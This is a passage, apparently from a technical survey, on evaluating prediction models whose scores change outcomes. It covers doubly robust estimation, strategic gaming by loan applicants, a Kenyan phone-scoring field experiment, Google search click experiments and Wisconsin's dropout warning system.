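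s₀(X) + (1 − T)(Y − s₀(X)) / (1 − π(X)), averaged over all borrowers.

The faulty model's predictions add up to 180 defaults. Among the 100 self-employed borrowers without a plan, it predicts 30 defaults, but 40 occur. Each of the 10 additional defaults counts 4 times, which adds 40 and brings the total back to 220.

A correct outcome model also makes up for wrong weights. If the lender wrongly gave these borrowers a weight of 2, weighting alone would yield 14 percent. The combined estimate would still be right, because the weights multiply only the outcome model's errors, which are zero here.

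When the model and the weight are both wrong, the remaining error is the product of their errors. If the model is 10 points too low for the self-employed and the weight is half of what it should be, the estimate for this group is 5 points too low and the overall estimate is 20 percent. Researchers can use flexible machine learning for both parts because two moderately small errors multiply to a very small one.

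### Comparing two scores

To evaluate a score, the lender replaces the default in these formulas with the score's loss. Suppose one score was fitted to all recorded outcomes. It forecasts 9 percent for salaried borrowers and 13.75 percent for the self-employed. Another was fitted only to borrowers without a plan and forecasts 10 and 40 percent. Their squared losses are:

| Outcomes used in the test | Score fitted to all records | Score fitted to borrowers without a plan |
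|---|---|---|
| All recorded outcomes | 0.097 | 0.124 |
| Borrowers without a plan, unweighted | 0.128 | 0.116 |
| Borrowers without a plan, weighted | 0.178 | 0.150 |

The standard test on all records prefers the score that would tell staff the self-employed hardly need help. The weighted test reverses the ranking.

Coston and colleagues found the same reversal in real data, using more than 30,000 calls to the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, each with over 1,000 features. They compared two models that predicted whether there would be another call about the family within six months. The first predicted this under past decisions about whom to investigate, and the second predicted it assuming no investigation. The first model did better on the standard test, and the two did about equally well when tested only on uninvestigated families. The second model did better at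 both ranking and calibration under doubly robust evaluation.

Nobody can observe what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation, so the researchers tested whether each model's scores also predicted which children social workers later removed from home. The standard model had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than chance, and the no-investigation model had 0.62. If the county kept investigating half of all calls, the standard model would screen out nearly half of the cases that ended in removal, while the no-investigation model would screen out 27 percent. This supports the doubly robust ranking if social workers are reasonably good judges of risk.

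### The two conditions

These methods depend on two conditions. First, the records must contain every reason for the decision that is also related to the outcome. Suppose staff offered plans to self-employed borrowers who sounded desperate on the phone, and 60 percent of those borrowers would have defaulted without a plan, instead of 40 percent. The true figure for all 1,000 borrowers would then be at least 28 percent. The table would not change, so both methods would still give 22 percent.

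Coston and colleagues say that this condition cannot be tested. They think it may be reasonable for the hotline because the data include most of what call screeners see. It is harder to defend where caseworkers interview people.

The second condition is that every kind of person had some chance of receiving each decision the lender wants to study. If staff had left only 4 of the 400 self-employed borrowers without a plan, each would count as 100 people, and a single extra default among them would raise the overall estimate by 10 percentage points. If staff had given all 400 a plan, the lender would have no outcomes to weight for self-employed borrowers without one.

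Strict rules based on a score create gaps in outcome data. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that decides who may receive ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. The hospital denies ECMO to patients with a predicted survival chance below 10 percent, including some stem-cell transplant patients. Their survival may worsen because they don't get ECMO. If ECMO improves enough to save them, the hospital's data won't show it.

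Experienced staff can create the same gap even without a rule. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for selective labels often fail even when the records are complete. They propose filling in some of the missing labels in cases where experts consistently agree. The model can then learn from these labels, but they are expert opinions, so a test that uses them can't show where the experts are wrong.

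An evaluator who rejects the first condition can still calculate a range. In the payment-plan table, 88 borrowers defaulted without a plan, and the 420 who received one might all have repaid or all have defaulted without it. The no-plan default rate is between 8.8 and 50.8 percent. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) takes a similar approach to comparing algorithms with human decision-makers. The paper derives ranges for certain losses when a judge may know things that aren't in the records, and gives single estimates only under the two conditions.

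Like the calculation for caseworkers' calls in the previous section, these methods also assume that treating one person doesn't change anyone else's outcome.

### Testing a model for a different hospital

Often the new population also differs from the old one. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for both hidden outcomes and a different mix of people. In the payment-plan example, suppose the lender wants the no-plan default rate at a branch where 80 percent of borrowers are self-employed, compared with 40 percent in its records. Each self-employed borrower without a plan counts as 4 × 2 = 8 people, and each salaried one as 1.25 × 1/3, or about 0.42. The estimated no-plan default rate is 34 percent. Ulichney and Coston use the doubly robust version of this calculation and fit its helper models on data not used in the evaluation.

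They tested the method on intensive-care records from American hospitals. The model's 1,095 training records and 730 test records came from one hospital with a typical mix of patients. They estimated the model's average error at three other hospitals: one with younger patients and more African American patients, one with more white patients, and one with older patients.

The main experiment used real patient features but simulated outcomes, so the researchers knew the true error. Older patients had a higher risk. About 30 percent of patients at the original hospital had a visible outcome, and across eight settings the researchers made visible outcomes increasingly scarce among older patients. They ran each setting 20 times.

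The combined method had the least bias at all three hospitals. Correcting only for the patient mix overestimated the error at every hospital, and by more as outcomes became scarcer among older patients. The combined method's advantage was less clear for total error, which also counts random variation. Correcting only for the mix did about as well at the hospital with younger patients, as did correcting only for hidden outcomes at the one with more white patients. At the third, the uncertainty was too large to tell which method was best.

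Ulichney and Coston then used four real outcomes, including signs of heart damage and low blood oxygen, which are recorded only if a doctor orders the lab test. For a marker of heart strain, the combined method gave a much larger error estimate at two of the new hospitals than correcting for hidden outcomes alone did. The true error is unknown, so the result shows that the choice of method can change the estimate substantially, but not which estimate is right.

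In further simulations, every method was biased when an unrecorded factor influenced both testing and outcomes, and also when the relationship between features and outcomes changed. The method assumes that this relationship is the same in both places, so that patients with the same features have the same risk. That assumption is false if doctors at the new hospital act on the model's predictions and change their patients' outcomes, and the estimated error is then not the error after deployment.

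### Predicting from predictions

An institution that has already used a score can try to estimate the score's effect on outcomes from old records. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proposes logging the score each person received, then fitting a second model that predicts the outcome from the person's features and logged score. To evaluate a new score, the institution enters the new values into the second model to predict the outcomes.

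They first show that without the log, a model fitted to features alone does worse after the score changes if the outcome rises by α for each unit of the score. Its average squared loss increases by α² times the average squared difference between the old and new scores, so doubling the change in scores quadruples the increase in loss.

Logging the score is not enough, however. Suppose x is a summary of a borrower's finances between 0 and 1, s is the score that sets the interest rate, and the chance of default is

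0.1 + 0.3x + 0.2s.

If the lender has always used s = x, its records show a default rate of 0.1 + 0.5x. The true formula, 0.1 + 0.5x and 0.1 + 0.5s all fit these records equally well. If the lender halved every score, a borrower with x = 0.8 would have a true default chance of 42 percent. The formula based only on finances, 0.1 + 0.5x, would give 50 percent, and the one based only on the score, 0.1 + 0.5s, would give 30 percent. More records of the same kind can't show which formula is right, because no two borrowers with the same finances ever had different scores. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for any score that is a fixed function of the features, unless the evaluator can assume something more about how features and score affect the outcome.

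Random variation in the score solves the problem, as it does in the lottery that Gower-Winter and Krempl propose. Suppose the lender had randomly added 0.1 to each score or subtracted 0.1 from it. Borrowers with x = 0.8 would have scores of 0.9 or 0.7 and default rates of 52 or 48 percent. Dividing the difference in default rates, 0.04, by the difference in scores, 0.2, gives the correct effect, 0.2. Without a further assumption about the shape of the response, we can draw conclusions only about scores these borrowers could have received, so their default rate at a score of 0.4 would still be a guess.

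The lender can also estimate the score's effect when scores are discrete. Suppose it assigns a score of 0.25 to everyone with x below 0.5 and 0.75 to everyone else. Borrowers just below the cutoff default at a rate of 30 percent and those just above it at 40 percent. Their finances are almost identical, so the 10-point jump must come from the 0.5 difference in score, which again gives an effect of 0.2 per unit of score. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the cutoff, and by itself it measures the effect only for borrowers near the cutoff. To apply the result to everyone, the lender has to assume that the score's effect doesn't depend on a borrower's finances.

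Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify another favorable case, in which the score depends on the features in a more complicated way than the rest of the outcome does. Suppose the score is s = x², where x measures a borrower's finances. If the direct effect of finances on default is linear, any curve in the default rate must come from the score. But if the direct effect is itself curved, the lender will attribute some of that curve to the score and won't be able to detect the mistake from the data.

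The experiments used census data with simulated responses, usually with 200,000 records. When the original score was a fixed linear function of the features, adding it as an input made predictions worse, because the fitted model attributed the outcome entirely to the score, as in the third formula above. When the score included even a little random noise, was rounded, or was a more complex function of the features, the model with the score as an input did about as well as one trained directly on data from the new score.

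Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation currently keeps lenders from randomizing interest rates in this way, and that public datasets rarely include past predictions. Rounded scores and cutoffs are already common, so logging the exact score and the decision it triggered may be more practical. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an application to Wisconsin's early warning system for high school dropouts. If the warnings led to effective help, a student with a higher logged risk should be more likely to graduate than a similar student with a lower one.

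Even with a good second model, someone must still choose the goal. In a simulation based on breast-cancer data, Gower-Winter and Krempl found that adding the prediction as a model input could greatly raise accuracy. But a system that picks whichever prediction is most likely to come true may recommend too much or too little care. They also used the same fitted model with a decision rule that aims for good outcomes instead.

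The method also assumes that a score affects only the person who receives it and that people's features do not change. Data on how outcomes respond to scores cannot be used to predict how many applicants will pay down a credit card before applying.

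## Predicting the response with a model of behavior

An evaluator can estimate how applicants would change their features under an untried rule by assuming what applicants want and how much effort or money each change would take. The evaluator then predicts what each person in the old records would do, updates the records to match, and tests the rule on them. The result depends on those assumptions, which researchers have compared with real data and, in Kenya, with a field experiment.

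### Strategic classification

Research on strategic classification usually starts from an institution that publishes a rule f, with f = 1 for a favorable decision and f = 0 for an unfavorable one. A person with features x gains g from a favorable decision and pays c(x, x′) to change those features to x′. Each person picks the x′ that maximizes

g·f(x′) − c(x, x′).

The institution anticipates these choices and picks the rule with the lowest loss on the data they produce.

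Suppose a lender gives everyone a loan, but offers a $100 discount to applicants who have at least $5,000 in the bank on the day they apply. Before anyone reacts to the rule, balances are spread evenly between $0 and $10,000, and 90 percent of applicants with at least $5,000 repay, compared with 30 percent of the others. The discount doesn't affect repayment. If we treat the discount as a prediction that the borrower will repay, and no discount as a prediction that they won't, the rule is right for 90 percent of the first group and 70 percent of the second, so its offline accuracy is 80 percent.

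An applicant can raise the balance for a day by borrowing from relatives and delaying bills. Suppose raising it by d thousand dollars costs $25 × d² in fees and trouble. Raising it by $2,000 then costs $100, which uses up the whole gain. Applicants with between $3,000 and $5,000 therefore raise their balance to exactly $5,000, and all others leave theirs unchanged.

These applicants, 20 percent of the total, now get the discount but still repay only 30 percent of the time. Accuracy among them falls from 70 to 30 percent, and overall accuracy falls from 80 to 72 percent.

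The lender could raise the cutoff to $7,000. On the old records, this cutoff has an accuracy of 64 percent because it denies the discount to applicants with $5,000 to $7,000, most of whom repay. After deployment, though, those applicants raise their balances to $7,000, while nobody with less than $5,000 finds it worthwhile to do so, and accuracy returns to 80 percent.

### Gaming and improvement

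The applicants in this example game the rule by changing a feature without changing the outcome the feature is supposed to predict. But some changes are real improvements. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, give the example of an exam that leads students to study and learn.

Suppose the applicants with $3,000 to $5,000 built up lasting savings instead, and so repaid 90 percent of the time. The accuracy of the $5,000 cutoff would rise to 84 percent after deployment, and the share of all borrowers who repay would rise from 60 to 72 percent. The old records are the same in both cases. If two thirds of these applicants improved and one third gamed the rule, deployed accuracy would equal offline accuracy, even though a fifth of all applicants had responded.

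An institution can influence whether people improve or game its rule. For instance, if a lender looked at savings over a whole year, borrowing from relatives for a day would be useless. *Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior* characterizes when a rule can lead people to put effort into improving instead of gaming, and proves that if any reasonable rule can do this, a simple linear one can too.

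Gaming can also make a feature more informative. If only reliable borrowers had relatives willing to lend them money, a temporarily raised balance would be a sign of reliability.

### Perfectly rational applicants

The example assumes that everyone knows the exact cutoff and controls their balance to the dollar. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) argue in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that this standard assumption is a poor basis for predicting how people respond.

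A model of perfectly rational people predicts patterns that real data often lack. After the lender deploys the $5,000 cutoff, the model predicts that 20 percent of applicants will have exactly $5,000 and nobody will have between $3,000 and $5,000. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that perfectly rational people always produce such a jump if they respond to a cutoff at all, even if their costs of responding differ. But American credit scores from 2003 show no visible jump at 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans, and Yelp restaurant ratings show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star.

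Scores on New York's high school exit exams clustered just above the passing marks because teachers who knew the cutoffs raised some students' scores. The clustering disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012, although students still had a strong incentive to pass. The credit data are weaker evidence, since lenders use different cutoffs and consider other information. They show only that borrowers don't respond as precisely as the standard model assumes, and borrowers may still take the rule into account.

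The standard model's conclusions about retraining also depend on every applicant being perfectly rational. If they all are, the $7,000 cutoff is performatively stable. If any share of applicants, however small, ignores the rule, no cutoff is stable. Under the $7,000 cutoff, only those applicants still have balances between $5,000 and $7,000, and 90 percent of them repay, so retraining lowers the cutoff to $5,000. Under that cutoff, many applicants have exactly $5,000 and only 30 percent of them repay, so retraining raises the cutoff again.

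The $7,000 cutoff also makes applicants with $5,000 to $7,000 spend an average of $33 on a discount that the lower cutoff would have given them for free. The social burden of a rule is the average cost that people with good outcomes must bear to be accepted. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that designing for perfectly rational people leads to the rule with the highest social burden within a broad class of models of behavior.

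They propose a noisy response model, in which each person responds rationally to a slightly wrong version of the rule. Suppose applicants' beliefs about the cutoff are spread evenly within $1,000 of the true value. Under the $5,000 cutoff, someone with $3,500 who thinks the cutoff is $4,500 raises the balance to $4,500 and doesn't get the discount. Someone with $3,500 who thinks it is $5,800 doesn't try. As a result, 7.5 percent of applicants get the discount by gaming, instead of 20 percent, and balances no longer pile up at one value.

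| Cutoff | Accuracy on old records | Deployed, perfectly rational applicants | Deployed, noisy response |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 80% | 72% | 77% |
| $7,000 | 64% | 80% | 70% |

If the response is noisy, a lender that assumes perfect rationality and chooses $7,000 does worse than one that trusts the offline test and chooses $5,000.

When responses are noisy, a small change in the rule produces only a small change in the data, so stable rules exist even when some people don't react. In simulations by Jagadeesan and colleagues, more noise led to less extreme cutoffs. They suggest that, before deploying anything, an institution could estimate the costs and the amount of noise from information about individuals.

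### When a wrong model is still useful

Every model of behavior is at least slightly wrong, and Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, study how much harm the error does. In their procedure, the institution first deploys a variety of randomly chosen predictors and records the data that follow each one. It then fits the unknown constants in an assumed model of how people respond, such as the cost of changing a feature. Finally, it calculates, without further deployments, which predictor would have the lowest loss if the fitted model were true.

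Let M be the largest error that the best-fitting version of the assumed response makes in predicting any candidate model's performative risk. Let S be the largest additional error from fitting the response to limited data. Lin and Zrnic prove that the chosen model's performative risk exceeds the lowest possible by at most 2(M + S). The procedure can underestimate the chosen model's risk by up to M + S and overestimate the optimal model's risk by the same amount, so the two errors can add up. Using four times as much data cuts S by about half but does not reduce M.

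They illustrate this with a forecast θ of a single event whose probability follows a curve as θ changes, while the forecaster assumes a straight line. For example, suppose the true probability is 0.5 + 0.1θ + 0.3θ², and the forecaster assumes 0.5 + βθ and fits β to forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even with unlimited data, β is 0.325 and the forecaster chooses a forecast of about 0.96. That forecast has a squared loss of 0.117, compared with 0.100 for the best forecast, θ = 1. But a forecaster who ignored the response and announced 0.5 would have a loss of 0.25.

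A search that assumes no model of behavior avoids M but needs far more deployments. If the institution does assume a model, the speed of the search depends on how well it can estimate a few constants, not on how complicated performative risk is. A bank will therefore probably do better with a rough model of its borrowers than with a search that needs more deployments than it can make.

The bank can't calculate M, though, because that requires the true performative risk of models it hasn't deployed. The guarantee can also be loose. If the assumed response is right for all but 2 percent of people and every loss is between 0 and 1, the permanent excess could be as high as 0.08.

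Kehrenberg and colleagues describe an alternative by Xue and Sun, who consider a set of possible responses around the best guess and choose the model whose worst result across that set is best. If the lender in the table thought either response was possible, it would keep the $5,000 cutoff, because its worst accuracy is 72 percent, compared with 70 percent for the other cutoff.

### When the effect is already known

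Sometimes an institution has good evidence about the response, for example from an earlier trial of a reminder letter. Kirev and colleagues show how to combine this knowledge with records from before deployment. Their main result covers yes-or-no predictions that change outcomes but not features. Let p(x) be the original probability of the outcome for people with features x. After deployment it becomes

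a₁p(x) + a₂ for people with a positive prediction, and
a₃p(x) + a₄ for people with a negative one.

If nobody responds, a₁ and a₃ are 1 and the other two constants are 0. Write P for shares of the old records. The share of wrong predictions after deployment is then

(1 − a₂)·P(predicted yes) − a₁·P(predicted yes, outcome yes) + a₃·P(predicted no, outcome yes) + a₄·P(predicted no).

Suppose a benefits agency fully checked 1,000 claims before it used any model. A new model would flag 100 of them, of which 60 were overpaid, and would miss 90 overpayments among the other 900. With 40 false alarms and 90 misses, its offline error rate is 13 percent. The agency plans to send each flagged claimant a letter that it knows will halve the chance of an overpayment, so a₁ is 0.5. The error rate after deployment will be 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.09 = 0.16, or 16 percent, because the letters turn 30 correct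 predictions into false alarms.

The agency can repeat this calculation for every candidate model and choose the one with the lowest estimate. Kirev and colleagues prove that, with enough old records, this choice will be close to the best available for any class of models that a learner could fit reliably without performativity. If the agency knows only that the letter multiplies the chance of an overpayment by between 0.4 and 0.6, the estimate for this model ranges from 15.4 to 16.6 percent.

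However, the constants must be the same for everyone. If a letter prevented honest mistakes but not deliberate fraud, an average effect measured in one trial would be wrong for a model that mostly flags deliberate fraud. Kirev and colleagues extend the method to some cases where features also change, but the evaluator must again know how they change.

### Measuring the cost of gaming in Kenya

In a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured people's responses directly, then used them to build a rule and tested it (*Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, 2025). Many Kenyan lenders score applicants by how they use their phones, and borrowers learn which behaviors raise their credit limits. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid people according to characteristics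 it predicted, such as income.

In some weeks, participants received a flat payment, which showed how they used their phones when their pay didn't depend on it. In other weeks, the app offered each person a randomly chosen amount for one behavior, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. A few offers instead deducted money for each action.

The researchers assumed that changing a behavior by d actions a week costs a person ½cd² cents. Someone paid b cents per action then does best by changing the behavior by b/c actions a week, so the researchers could estimate c from the average response to the random payments. For texts sent, c was about 0.035, so paying one cent per text would produce about 29 more texts a week. For calls made, c was 0.48, so the same payment per call would produce about 2 more calls a week. Incoming calls and texts were harder to change than outgoing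 ones, and complicated measures, such as how much a person's texting varies from day to day, were harder still. Responses rose roughly in proportion to the payment, as the assumed cost implies, though people reacted less to losing money than to earning it.

The researchers then built two rules for each characteristic, with at most three behaviors in each. The standard rule came from LASSO, a regression method that drops weak predictors, and was the best fit to ordinary weeks. For the adjusted rule, they predicted how each person would change behavior under any set of coefficients, and chose the coefficients that gave the lowest squared error when applied to that predicted behavior.

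Predictions get worse because people change their behavior by different amounts. If everyone changed by the same amount, subtracting a constant from all the predictions would correct for it. Someone in the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change behavior as someone in the 10th, so behaviors that are easy to change become noisy once money depends on them. The standard income rule paid 0.63 cents per call made, deducted 0.40 cents per text sent, and paid 0.07 cents per text received. The adjusted rule still paid 0.54 cents per call but deducted only 0.11 cents per text sent. It also replaced texts received with evening texts, which are harder to change.

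In the final weeks, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it predicted, for example, that they were high earners. A lottery decided which rule applied and whether participants saw its formula, along with a calculator for their earnings. The table gives the root mean squared error, in dollars, between what a rule paid and what it should have paid given the person's true characteristic, combining all the characteristics tested.

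| | Standard rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, from ordinary weeks | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Predicted by the model of behavior, formula shown | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Actual, formula hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Actual, formula shown | 4.64 | 4.13 |

In offline evaluation, the standard rule was better by 8 cents. When participants could see the formula, the adjusted rule was better by 51 cents, or 11 percent, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). For income alone, the adjusted rule was better by 19 cents, but with only 164 weekly observations, that difference could easily be due to chance.

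With the formula hidden, the offline figures were nearly right, and the rules' errors differed by only 7 cents (p = 0.09). Participants seemed to be guessing: only 38.5 percent of the estimated changes in behavior went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4 percent when participants saw the formula. Showing the formula raised the standard rule's error by 23 percent. If an institution had switched to the adjusted rule when it published the formula, its error would have risen by 9 percent. But these figures come from a few weeks of play, and Björkegren and colleagues warn that people may eventually work out a secret rule, and that the institution can't foresee when.

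The model of behavior predicted the adjusted rule's error well but greatly overestimated the standard rule's. It predicted $7.78, and the actual error was $4.64. The 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* concludes that the model is better at ranking rules than at predicting the size of their errors. It suggests that the model works by avoiding rules that are very easy to game, so rough estimates of the costs may be enough.

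The appendix also gives reasons to expect a smaller gain elsewhere. The researchers preferred characteristics where the two rules differed substantially, probably the ones where the adjustment matters most. Some participants had also contributed to the cost estimates for the behaviors in the rule they later faced, although excluding these participants made little difference to the results when the formula was shown.

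The experiment tested only gaming, because sending fewer texts doesn't change a person's income. It can't show how borrowers would respond to a loan offer, or whether they would repay. A lender using the same method would also have to assume that the costs stay the same when more than $10 is at stake, which is a claim of policy invariance.

The researchers also used their fitted model to simulate repeated retraining. The retrained rule came close to the adjusted rule's performance after about four rounds, then got worse. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the retrained rule ended up worse than the original.

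Measuring the costs took months of randomized payments, so the researchers also asked 171 people, including 13 experts, to guess the costs by predicting how Kenyan phone users would respond to various payments. The guesses correlated with the measured costs at only 0.30. Even so, in a simulation with the formula shown, an income rule based on the guesses had an error of $3.64, compared with $3.88 for the standard rule and $3.59 for one based on the measured costs. The guesses made no difference for intelligence.

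## Experiments and random samples after deployment

To learn how people respond, the researchers in Nairobi paid them to change their behavior. An institution that plans to launch a score, or already uses one, can learn from its own cases instead. What it can learn depends largely on whether it varies treatment for no one, for individual applicants, or for everyone in an office or region.

### Silent scoring before launch

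In silent scoring, or shadow mode, a new model scores live cases but nobody acts on the scores. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a silent test of a model that predicts homelessness. In September 2022, the model produced a list of 100 people at risk, while rental assistance still went to people chosen through the existing process. Over the next year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, close to the model's expected precision of about 20 percent.

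Silent scoring records a model's predictions before the outcomes occur, without anyone using them. This avoids leakage, where old records contain information that staff entered only after the outcome. But people can't react to a score that nobody uses, so silent scoring still estimates Risk(θ, D(φ)), the loss on data that the current policy produces. In one silent test for housing assistance, the model's list overlapped little with the people whom the existing process helped, so using the model would have changed who got assistance. The team planned a randomized trial to learn whether the assistance would have kept those people housed. A silent test exposes nobody to a bad model, but its operators have a list of people at risk and don't act on it.

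### Lotteries over individuals

A benefits agency can decide by lottery whether a caseworker sees a claim's score, or whether a high-scoring claimant gets an early phone call. These lotteries measure different effects. Suppose that 20 percent of high-scoring claimants get a call when the caseworker can't see the score, that 50 percent get one when the caseworker can, and that each call prevents $300 of overpayments. The lottery over scores would measure an average saving of $90 per high-scoring claim, and the lottery over calls would measure $300.

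*Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) recommends estimating a score's effect on decisions separately from the decisions' effect on outcomes, because a score can improve outcomes only by changing decisions. If showing caseworkers the score saved nothing, the agency would need to know whether they had ignored it or the calls had failed. The effect on decisions also depends on the model. Staff who get too many alerts may stop responding, so a trial of a model that flags few claims is weak evidence about one that flags many. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) similarly asks evaluators to specify whether clinicians follow or modify a model's recommendations, and whether patients then get the treatment the clinicians intended.

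A lottery also leaves some high-risk cases untreated when a fixed rule would treat them all. The lack of such cases under fixed rules is a common problem in hospitals, according to *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025). In the earlier example of 1,000 borrowers, the lender could withhold the payment plan from a random half of the 100 it labeled high-risk. About 25 of those 50 would default, compared with 2 or 3 of the 50 who received the plan, so the lender would learn both that its forecast of 50 percent was right and that the plan works. Withholding the plan would lead to about 22 additional defaults.

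The institution may replace its model before a trial ends. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) builds on an assumption from earlier work that two models lead to the same outcomes wherever their predictions agree. Under that assumption, if a new model agrees with the tested one in 95 percent of cases, the share of bad outcomes can differ by at most 5 percentage points. The paper also assumes that a correct prediction leads to outcomes no worse than an incorrect one. This second assumption is plausible for a diagnosis, but not for a lender that correctly identifies a risky borrower and then raises the price of the loan.

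### Performative power

Experiments can also measure how much influence an institution has. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as the most it could change people's data, on average, through any action available to it. Write z(u) for person u's present data and z_f(u) for the same person's data if the firm deployed predictor f. Then

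P = the maximum, over all f, of the average expected distance between z(u) and z_f(u).

The sensitivity ε is a rate per unit of change in the model's parameters, whereas P is a total. P also counts each person's change separately, so changes in opposite directions don't cancel out.

When P is small, old data can be used to estimate a candidate model's deployed loss accurately. Data from any past model and data the candidate would produce are each at most P away from the present data, so they are at most 2P away from each other. If L is the limit on how fast the loss changes with a person's data, an offline estimate of the deployed loss is off by at most 2LP. The test may underestimate the chosen candidate's loss and overestimate the best candidate's, so the chosen candidate's deployed loss can exceed the best one's by at most 4LP. If no available model would change the records of more than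 3 people in 100, and every loss is between 0 and 1, that limit is 0.12. Hardt and colleagues also show that, in a simple market model, competition between just two firms can reduce P to zero.

Experimenters can't try every action, but the effect of any one action is a lower bound on P. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured such effects in online search. Their browser extension rearranged the results page before the user saw it, choosing the arrangement at random for each search. Over five months, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, nearly all of them on Google.

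The top result got 43 percent of clicks in its usual place and 24 percent when the extension swapped it with the second result. Google's performative power over clicks on the top result was therefore at least 19 percentage points among these users. Moving the result down two places lowered its click rate by 27 points. On pages with a shopping box, the combination of ads, the box and a drop of one place reduced the top result's clicks by 66 percent. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google 2.42 billion euros for similar conduct, in which it demoted rival shopping services and displayed its own prominently.

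Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks. Google's click data would therefore seem to confirm any of these rankings, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call them all close to performatively stable.

The researchers recruited participants personally, so the figures may not hold for all users. They also had to assume that the arrangement of results in one search doesn't affect what a person does in the next, and they kept the changes too small to notice to make this plausible. The European Commission's investigation had included an experiment on Bing that ended after a week because users were sensitive to the worse results. If Google demoted good results permanently, people might learn to scroll further or switch to another search engine, which the researchers' experiment can't measure.

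### What individual lotteries miss

A lottery over individuals compares two treatments for one person while everyone else's treatment stays the same, but a full launch changes everyone's treatment at once. Hardt and colleagues note that extending an individual effect to a whole population requires assuming non-interference, meaning that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's behavior.

Suppose overpayments average $500 per claim, and scoring a claim reduces its own overpayment by $60. In one version of the example, news of the checks also makes all claimants more careful, which lowers the average overpayment by another $80 if the agency scores every claim and $40 if it scores half. In the other version, claimants instead share tips on avoiding checks, which raises the average by the same amounts.

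| Average overpayment | News of checks spreads | Tips on avoiding checks spread |
|---|---|---|
| No claims scored | $500 | $500 |
| Half scored by lottery: scored claims | $400 | $480 |
| Half scored by lottery: unscored claims | $460 | $540 |
| All claims scored | $360 | $520 |

The estimated saving from the lottery is $60 in both columns. A full launch would save $140 in the first column and lose $20 in the second. Adding more claims to the lottery would make the $60 estimate more precise, but no closer to the result of a full launch in either column.

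The lottery also takes place after people apply, so it cannot detect changes in who applies. If a reputation for harsh checks keeps eligible people from claiming, they never enter the trial.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

An institution that already uses a cutoff can apply the regression discontinuity design described earlier, comparing people just above the cutoff with people just below it. This requires no lottery and puts no new burden on anyone, but it works only if people can't aim for one side of the cutoff. *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) cites a 2011 study by Camacho and Conover as an example of people adapting to a poverty score used to allocate benefits.

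Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) is the most thorough case study. From 2012, the state used more than 40 features to estimate each middle school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) covers about 215,000 eighth-graders in four cohorts. The system labeled about 11 percent of students high-risk and 6 percent moderate-risk. Fewer than 70 percent of the high-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of the moderate-risk group and nearly 97 percent of the low-risk group.

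The AUC was 0.80, below the 0.86 that the system's designer had estimated. Effective help for low-scoring students may have lowered it, or the original estimate may have been too high. The scores also understated students' chances of graduating, as they would if the warnings had worked. However, White students with scores of about 0.35 graduated about 80 percent of the time, a gap far too large for the warnings alone to explain. Non-White students with the same graduation rate had scores close to 0.6. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would therefore have reached White students before non-White students at equal risk.

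To test whether the labels helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared students within a narrow window around each boundary between labels, in districts that looked at the scores at least once a year. The state's system creates a range around each student's score by adding and subtracting a margin, usually about 0.03. It labels the student high-risk if the whole range is below 0.785, low-risk if the whole range is above it, and moderate-risk otherwise.

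| Change of label | Window | Students | Effect on graduation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high | ±0.005 | 952 | +5.7 points | −4 to 15.5 |
| Moderate to high | ±0.01 | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Moderate to high | ±0.02 | 3,461 | +2.4 points | −2.5 to 7.3 |
| Low to moderate | ±0.01 | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 |

An effect of 5 points would be large, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect or slight harm. The comparison seems fair, because students on either side of the cutoff had similar characteristics and their scores did not bunch there. But with only 1,888 students, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least about 10 points. To detect a 5-point effect that reliably, the researchers would have needed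 nearly four times as many students near the cutoff.

Even a precise estimate would have left out some effects. If counselors have a fixed number of hours and move them from moderate-risk to high-risk students, the high-risk students gain partly because the moderate-risk students lose counselor time. If the high-risk students gained 3 points and the moderate-risk students lost 2, the effect would look like 5 points. Any benefit to a whole school wouldn't appear at all. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* adds that nobody systematically recorded what help students received in response to DEWS, so researchers can't tell whether schools didn't act or gave help that didn't work.

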